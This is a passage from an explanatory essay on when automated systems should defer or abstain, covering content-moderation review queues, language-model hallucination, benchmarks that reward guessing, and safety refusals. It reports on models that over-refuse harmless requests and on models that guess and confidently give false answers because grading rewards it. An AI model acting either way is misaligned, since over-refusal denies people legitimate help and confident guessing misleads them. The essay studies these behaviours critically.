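Meta also created an Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. Meta says that, on the Board's recommendation, it let more users clear a first, minor strike by completing a short course on the rules. The scheme removed more than two million strikes, and nearly half of the users who answered a question about it said they had not known the rule they broke. The course reduces the penalty for a removal, whether or not the removal was right. Meta says the Board will also examine how Meta disables accounts, where a mistake can make the user lose much more than a single post.

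### Counting the queue as a cost

YouTube and Meta both changed how readily a classifier removes a post. A platform also has to decide which posts its reviewers see, and Lykouris and Weng (2024) give a rule for this in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. They note that Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Unlike Chow's rule, theirs makes the penalty for sending a post to review depend on how many posts are already waiting.

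Each post belongs to a type *k*, defined by features that software can extract, such as its wording. In every period that it is visible, a harmful post does some harm and a harmless one has some value. The software knows only the averages for each type, while a reviewer can tell what the individual post is. The rule, called BACID, works as follows:

1. **Choose a default.** Show the post if its type does more good than harm on average, and hide it otherwise. This default applies until a reviewer changes it.
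2. **Estimate the cost of the doubt.** Let *r*ₖ be the expected loss per period under that default. For a visible post it is the expected harm, and for a hidden one the expected value lost. If people would view the post for *ℓ*ₖ periods, leaving it unreviewed costs *r*ₖ*ℓ*ₖ.
3. **Compare this cost with the queue.** Send the post to review only if *β**r*ₖ*ℓ*ₖ ≥ *Q*ₖ, where *Q*ₖ is the number of posts of that type already waiting. The weight *β* is 1/√(*Kℓ*), with *K* the number of types and *ℓ* the longest lifetime.
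4. **Choose what to review next.** Take the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed, and review its oldest post.

In this invented example there are three types of post, each with a lifetime of 500 periods, so *β* is about 0.026:

| Type | Chance of being harmful | Harm if harmful | Value if harmless | Default | *r*ₖ | Send to review if the number waiting is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
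| A | 40% | 1 | 1 | Visible | 0.4 | 5 or fewer |
| B | 95% | 1 | 1 | Hidden | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 10% | 10 | 2 | Visible | 1.0 | 12 or fewer |

The classifier is much less sure about type A than about type C, but type C should get priority for review because its rare harmful posts do so much damage. A system that sent only borderline scores to review would not account for this damage. The limits also adjust automatically, so more posts keep their default when reviewers go home and the queues fill, and more qualify for review once reviewers return and the queues shorten.

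### Why the extremes fail

Lykouris and Weng compare BACID with two simpler policies in a case where one post arrives per period and reviewers can handle half of the posts. The first policy lets the software decide everything, which leaves the reviewers idle. The second sends every post to review, so the queue grows without limit, and eventually reviewers reach each post only after people have stopped viewing it, when a review no longer protects anybody.

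Lykouris and Weng measure each policy by its regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal policy that has the same reviewers but no waiting. In the worst case, regret for both simple policies grows in proportion to the lifetime of posts. For BACID, it grows at most with the square root of that lifetime, so if posts stay in circulation 100 times as long, the upper limit on regret rises tenfold. They also prove that no fixed, non-random policy can guarantee slower growth than the square root in general.

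In a simulation where staffing alternated between nine reviewers and two, BACID's regret stayed close to zero, while the other policies did much worse. One of those policies adjusted to the staffing changes but ignored how many posts were actually waiting, so adjusting to staffing alone was not enough to match BACID.

### Posts that nobody reviews

A platform has to learn the averages for each type of post from its reviewers' decisions, and it gets no decisions about posts that it never sends them. Lykouris and Weng show how this can fail with an example in which half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, and text posts stay in circulation much longer. A common learning method assumes that review might be very useful for each type. But the text queue is always longer, so text always goes first and reviewers never see a video. Without any data on videos, the software leaves all of them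 up.

The proposed solution is a second queue that holds one post. When the software cannot yet determine whether a type of post should be visible or hidden, it puts a post of that type there, and reviewers take it before anything else. This takes little time and provides the examples needed to classify that type. Meta faces a version of this problem, because it now uses language models to remove posts from review queues when the models are highly confident the posts are harmless.

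The theory has large gaps. It leaves out appeals and assumes that reviewers are always right and that the platform knows how long each post will attract viewers. It also assumes that a post does the same harm in every period, although many posts get most of their views early. The simulations use invented posts, as do those in *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, 2026), a later study of how to learn such a rule while keeping the queues under control.

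Even so, the model casts doubt on YouTube's reasoning in 2020. In BACID, the choice between showing and hiding a post does not depend on the review queue. A shortage of reviewers prolongs both wrongful removals and failures to remove harmful posts, so it is not in itself a reason to prefer either mistake. If leaving up a video that endangers children is nine times as bad as removing a harmless one, the platform should hide any video with more than a 10% chance of endangering children, whether the review takes an hour or never happens. That would justify YouTube's low threshold for child safety, but it would do so in normal times too. For milder violations, the shortage alone would not justify removing videos that were probably harmless.

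*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a classifier whose reliability drifts over time. It finds that once the workload and the drift together pass a certain point, no policy for allocating the available reviewers can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing forever. The platform then has to hire more reviewers, improve the classifier or accept a lower standard.

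## Language models that decline to answer

A moderation system must either show a post or hide it, but a chatbot can reply to a question in many ways, including "I don't know". Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a model lacks the facts it needs, it often writes a plausible but false answer, which researchers call a hallucination.

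A language model may have two separate defaults for declining a question, one for when it lacks the answer and one for when its developer does not want it to help with the request.

### Confidence in free text

An X-ray classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the reply is true.

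Suppose a user asks for somebody's birthday, and the model gives a probability of 30% to "7 March", 25% to "March 7" and 15% to "the seventh of March". With a threshold of 50%, the model would abstain if the operator scored each wording separately, but answer if the operator added them up, because the date has a total probability of 70%. Length also lowers the score. A reply of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of only 36%, even if the fact in it is certain. A long reply such as a biography makes many claims, and a single score cannot show which of them are doubtful.

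Language models already compute token probabilities, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. They work best for short answers in a fixed format. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a test in which GPT-4's probabilities for the options A to D were well calibrated after its initial training. The paper contrasts this with models that have had further training, whose probabilities may be less reliable.

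An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found these statements of limited use, and others that improved them with the right prompt or further training.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Suppose a program asks a model ten times when a bridge opened. Six replies give 1931 in various wordings, three give 1932 and one gives 1913. The program groups replies with the same meaning, usually with the help of a language model, and takes the share of the largest group, 0.6, as its confidence in 1931. It would answer if the threshold were 0.5 and abstain if it were 0.75. Researchers also measure the spread of meanings with semantic entropy, −∑ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is each group's share. Here it is 0.90, compared with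 0 if all ten replies agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Checking whether repeated answers agree works well for detecting when a model lacks the necessary knowledge and gives arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls this confabulation. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

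Comparing a model's answers to the same question works less well for detecting errors that the model repeats. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, although the correct answer is 1. At least five of the ten replies therefore gave the same wrong number. An operator has to test the method on questions with known answers before choosing a threshold. Asking ten times also takes about ten times as much computation as asking once.

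### Errors from the initial training

Kalai and colleagues explain why models produce false answers and why later training does not get rid of them. During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but it cannot work out a birthday it has never encountered.

The researchers prove this by comparing writing a reply with an easier task, judging whether a given reply is valid. Half of the replies to be judged come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if it accepts the replies to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If *v* is the share of replies it misjudges and |*V*| is the number of valid replies, the rate at which it writes errors is at least

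2*v* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.5%. *δ* is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted replies and the total probability the training text gives them, and pretraining tends to keep it small. If the model cannot distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, *v* is close to one half, and the minimum error rate is close to 100%.

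The researchers also prove that, for arbitrary facts like these, the error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong.

A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but *δ* would be large because the model would no longer imitate its training text. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for models that have just finished pretraining. Developers train these models further before release and could teach them to abstain.

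### Why guessing pays

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade each answer as either right or wrong. On these, "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, answering has an expected score of *p*. Abstaining also scores 0, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

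Now suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points. The expected score for answering becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*, which is positive when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make the model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, the examiner sets *L*/(1 + *L*) = *t*, which gives

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper lists 2 for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*, where *d* is the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error, both measured relative to a right answer.

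Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust to it. They also want to change the main benchmarks in this way, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if dozens of others reward guessing.

The derivation proves that these benchmarks reward guessing, but not that they cause most of the hallucination in current models. Whether they do depends on how strongly developers train and select models for benchmark scores, which is outside the scope of the derivation.

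### Two models on the same questions

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last four rows of this table are calculated from the post's figures, with scores per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
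| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1, even gpt-5-thinking-mini would score higher by abstaining on every question, because it is wrong more than half the time when it answers.

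OpenAI chose this example to illustrate its argument, and the two models differ in more than their tendency to abstain. The scores with penalties are also hypothetical, because a model told about a penalty might answer fewer questions.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested that possibility in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and described the scoring in each question, with rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but all four still had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them.

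The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. When the questions did not mention the scoring, the safeguard reduced both wrong and right answers, so a developer judged on accuracy would have had a reason not to use it. When the questions did mention the scoring, it improved every model's score at every penalty.

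At a penalty of zero, the researchers replaced abstaining with choosing the better of the two answers, so the improvement there shows only that a second attempt can raise accuracy. The results at the other penalties are better support for the proposal. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and they did not design the experiment to rank the four models.

### Questions without an answer

The questions in SimpleQA have answers, though a model may not have learned them. AbstentionBench, a benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, mixes answerable questions with more than 35,000 that nobody could answer definitively. It combines 20 datasets and covers six types of question. The example about the dog is theirs, and the others are invented.

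| Type | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows | What did Homer look like? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Einstein win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since training | Who holds the marathon record now? |
| Subjective | It depends on the person | Is it better to live by the sea or in the mountains? |
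| Underspecified context | A necessary fact is missing | How much of a drug prescribed at 5 mg per kg should a dog get, if its weight is unknown? |
| Underspecified intent | The request has several meanings | How far is Springfield? |

A model passed if it abstained, which could mean replying "I don't know", asking for missing information, such as a dog's weight, pointing out a false assumption or answering only part of the question.

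The main comparison covered GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 32B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 7B and four Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Performance ranged from almost perfect abstention on one set of unknowable questions to almost no correct abstentions on a set of medical questions. The larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than the smallest.

Kirichenko and colleagues' most surprising result was that models abstained less after reasoning training, which teaches them to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, than in the models they were built from. It also fell on mathematics and science questions, which such training emphasises. The models often invented the missing information and then used it to solve the problem.

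Allowing s1.1 to reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Its written reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found internal signs that reasoning models had detected an unsolvable problem, although they did not abstain. Models may therefore already contain the information needed for a better default.

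Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the cause is the training, which rewards correct final answers. A model trained only on problems with a solution gets no reward for reporting that a problem has none. They found a smaller version of the same effect in Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers.

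Reasoning does not always have this effect. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Another reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on half of its questions. The results may differ because the benchmarks test different skills. Extra reasoning may help a model detect that it cannot recall a fact, but make it more likely to fill a gap in a badly posed problem. The developers may also have rewarded abstention differently.

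Kirichenko and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether each reply counted as an abstention. It agreed with human judgements 88% of the time on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Neither is a reasoning model, so the judge could be less accurate on replies from reasoning models, which matter most for the 24% figure. The models in the study are also old by now, and developers may have changed how they train models since.

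In the meantime, operators can use the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, to describe the situations that call for abstention. Such a prompt increased abstention in both kinds of model without causing many unnecessary abstentions.

### Newer models under a penalty

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, equal to the reward for a right one, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%.

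Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, updates the results as new models appear. The table combines results from the original paper with the rankings in *AA-Omniscience* from April 2026, a later edition from September, and *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from November.

| Date | Version | Highest scores | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus 4.8 | Grok 4 |
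| April 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 33, Claude Opus 4.7 26, GPT-5.5 20 | GPT-5.5, 57% |
| September 2026 | 1 | GPT-6 Astra 44, Claude Fable 5.1 43 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon 54, Claude Opus 5.5 48, Claude Fable 5.1 46 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% |

In November 2025, only three models scored above zero. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), Anthropic's models led because they gave fewer wrong answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's models ranked where they did mainly because they gave more right ones. The best score on the same version rose from 4.8 to 44 within ten months. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores can't be compared with earlier ones.

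Memorised test questions probably don't explain the high scores. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the average scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

A less accurate model can be the better choice if it gives fewer wrong answers. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April, but its score implies that it answered 37% of the questions wrongly and left about 6% without a full answer. In November, the published rates imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%, compared with 68% and 22% for Claude Fable 5.1. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2. Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, as it might be for someone who checks every answer anyway.

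Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September, at 1%, so it must have declined almost every question it could not answer. A buyer who looked only at this rate could choose a model that rarely answers.

A company's newer models do not always abstain more than its older ones. In a September 2026 document, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower.

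At least one general ranking now penalises wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience, which penalises them, as one of the nine tests in the company's main index of model intelligence. Developers who want to rank high on that index have some reason to discourage guessing, though the other eight tests may reward it.

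### Refusing on safety grounds

A model may refuse a question it can answer because its developer considers the answer dangerous. This kind of refusal is based on estimated harm rather than low confidence. A search engine or a pharmacist can supply a drug dose that a chatbot lacks, but if the chatbot refuses because it misclassifies a nurse's question as a poisoner's, the remedy is to assess requests more accurately.

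A false answer usually harms the person who asked for it, so a user can reasonably choose to hear a model's doubtful guess. Help with a cyberattack harms somebody else, and the user cannot consent to the attack on the victim's behalf.

Some benchmarks do not separate safety refusals from admissions of ignorance. AA-Omniscience has no penalty for refusing to answer, whatever the reason, so a model that declined a health question on safety grounds would get the same score as one that declined because it didn't know the answer. A very cautious model could therefore look better at recognising the limits of its knowledge than it is.

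### Three defaults for a flagged request

When a safeguard flags a request as possibly harmful, the system can refuse, answer in part, or pass the request to another model.

Refusing is the fail-closed option. It withholds the most from malicious users, but also from honest users whose requests look suspicious. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, on coding tests related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more of the legitimate ones.

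**Answering in part** means giving the user the safe portion of an answer and leaving out the rest. A model might explain which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and what to do after an accident, without describing how to produce a toxic gas deliberately. Deciding how much to include is difficult. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5's replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some harm-reduction contexts, where the aim is to make a risky activity less dangerous for people who will do it anyway. A model can also leave out too much, including something a person needs to stay safe. It should also tell the user that the answer is partial, since they may otherwise assume it is complete.

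**Passing the request to another model** keeps the service running, presumably with a model that can do less harm. In a revised system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) from June 2026, Anthropic describes a safeguard that hands certain requests about developing advanced language models to an Opus model. According to the revision, this safeguard no longer differs in nature from Claude Fable 5's other safeguards, which suggests that those hand requests over too.

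A system that switches to another model when the first declines to answer is fail-degraded, like a car in limp-home mode. The user still gets an answer, but it may be worse, and a user who isn't told about the switch may blame the question or trust the answer too much. Researchers can have a similar problem interpreting test results. Artificial Analysis lists some Claude results with labels such as "Opus 4.8 Fallback", so those scores may reflect two models instead of one.

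Each default can be best at a different level of suspicion. Suppose helping with a harmful request has a loss of 100 and refusing a harmless one has a loss of 1. Passing a harmless request to a weaker model has a loss of 0.2, and passing on a harmful one has a loss of 10, because the weaker model can give only a tenth as much help. If *h* is the probability that the request is harmful, the expected losses are:

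| Default | Expected loss | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in full | 100*h* | *h* is below 0.2% |
| Pass to the weaker model | 10*h* + 0.2(1 − *h*) | *h* is between 0.2% and 7.4% |
| Refuse | 1 − *h* | *h* is above 7.4% |

Without the weaker model, the system should refuse whenever *h* exceeds about 1%. With it, the system refuses fewer requests, but the safeguard intervenes on many more, including some the system would otherwise have answered in full. A developer that reported only refusals would appear to have become less restrictive, even though more users were getting less than the best answer.

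### How often models refuse by mistake

Developers test for mistaken refusals with requests that are harmless but may touch on sensitive subjects. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a system card from before 2026, relays these rates from Anthropic:

| Model | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05% |

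In July 2026, Anthropic described the rate for Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. It also reported that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat service. A business that uses the same model with other instructions, or none, may get different results, so a published rate applies only to the setup the developer tested.

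These rates are low, but most refusals could still be mistakes if harmful requests are rare. Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's test. If it refused all of those, and one in every thousand requests were harmful, then out of a million requests it would refuse about 998 harmful ones and 2,298 harmless ones, so 70% of its refusals would be wrong. Most failed fingerprint matches in the ration shops were false alarms for the same reason.

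The share is probably lower in everyday use, because the mistakes were mostly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, which few people ask about. But those few people are affected repeatedly. A security engineer or someone who works with trafficking victims may meet refusals every week, even if the average user never does. Developers would have to publish rates by profession or subject, as well as an overall average, to show this difference.

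### After the model declines

Benchmarks and refusal rates measure what a model outputs, so they provide little evidence of what users do after a model declines to answer. Users may search elsewhere, ask another chatbot, drop the question or assume that nobody knows the answer. The deferral experiments with clinicians and financial advice come closer to measuring this, but their participants had to make a decision whatever the tool did, whereas chatbot users can leave without making one.

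What people do after a model abstains could matter more than the model's error rate. Suppose 100 people each ask gpt-5-thinking-mini one SimpleQA question, and it gives 26 of them a wrong answer and abstains for 52. If those 52 look the answer up in a reliable source, 26 people are misinformed in total. If they all ask o4-mini instead, and it is wrong on 75% of their questions, another 39 are misinformed, for a total of 65. That is not much better than the 75 who would have been misinformed if everyone had asked o4-mini first. The total could be higher than 65, because questions on which one model abstains are probably harder than average for the other.

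A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to different replies when the model is unsure. Some would see "I don't know", others a guess with a warning, and others a link to a source that might contain the answer. The developer would then ask users what they believe the answer is and how long they took to find it. For refusals, the developer could ask independent reviewers to pick out the harmless requests, then contact the people who made them to learn whether they got what they needed, where they found it, and how going without it affected them.
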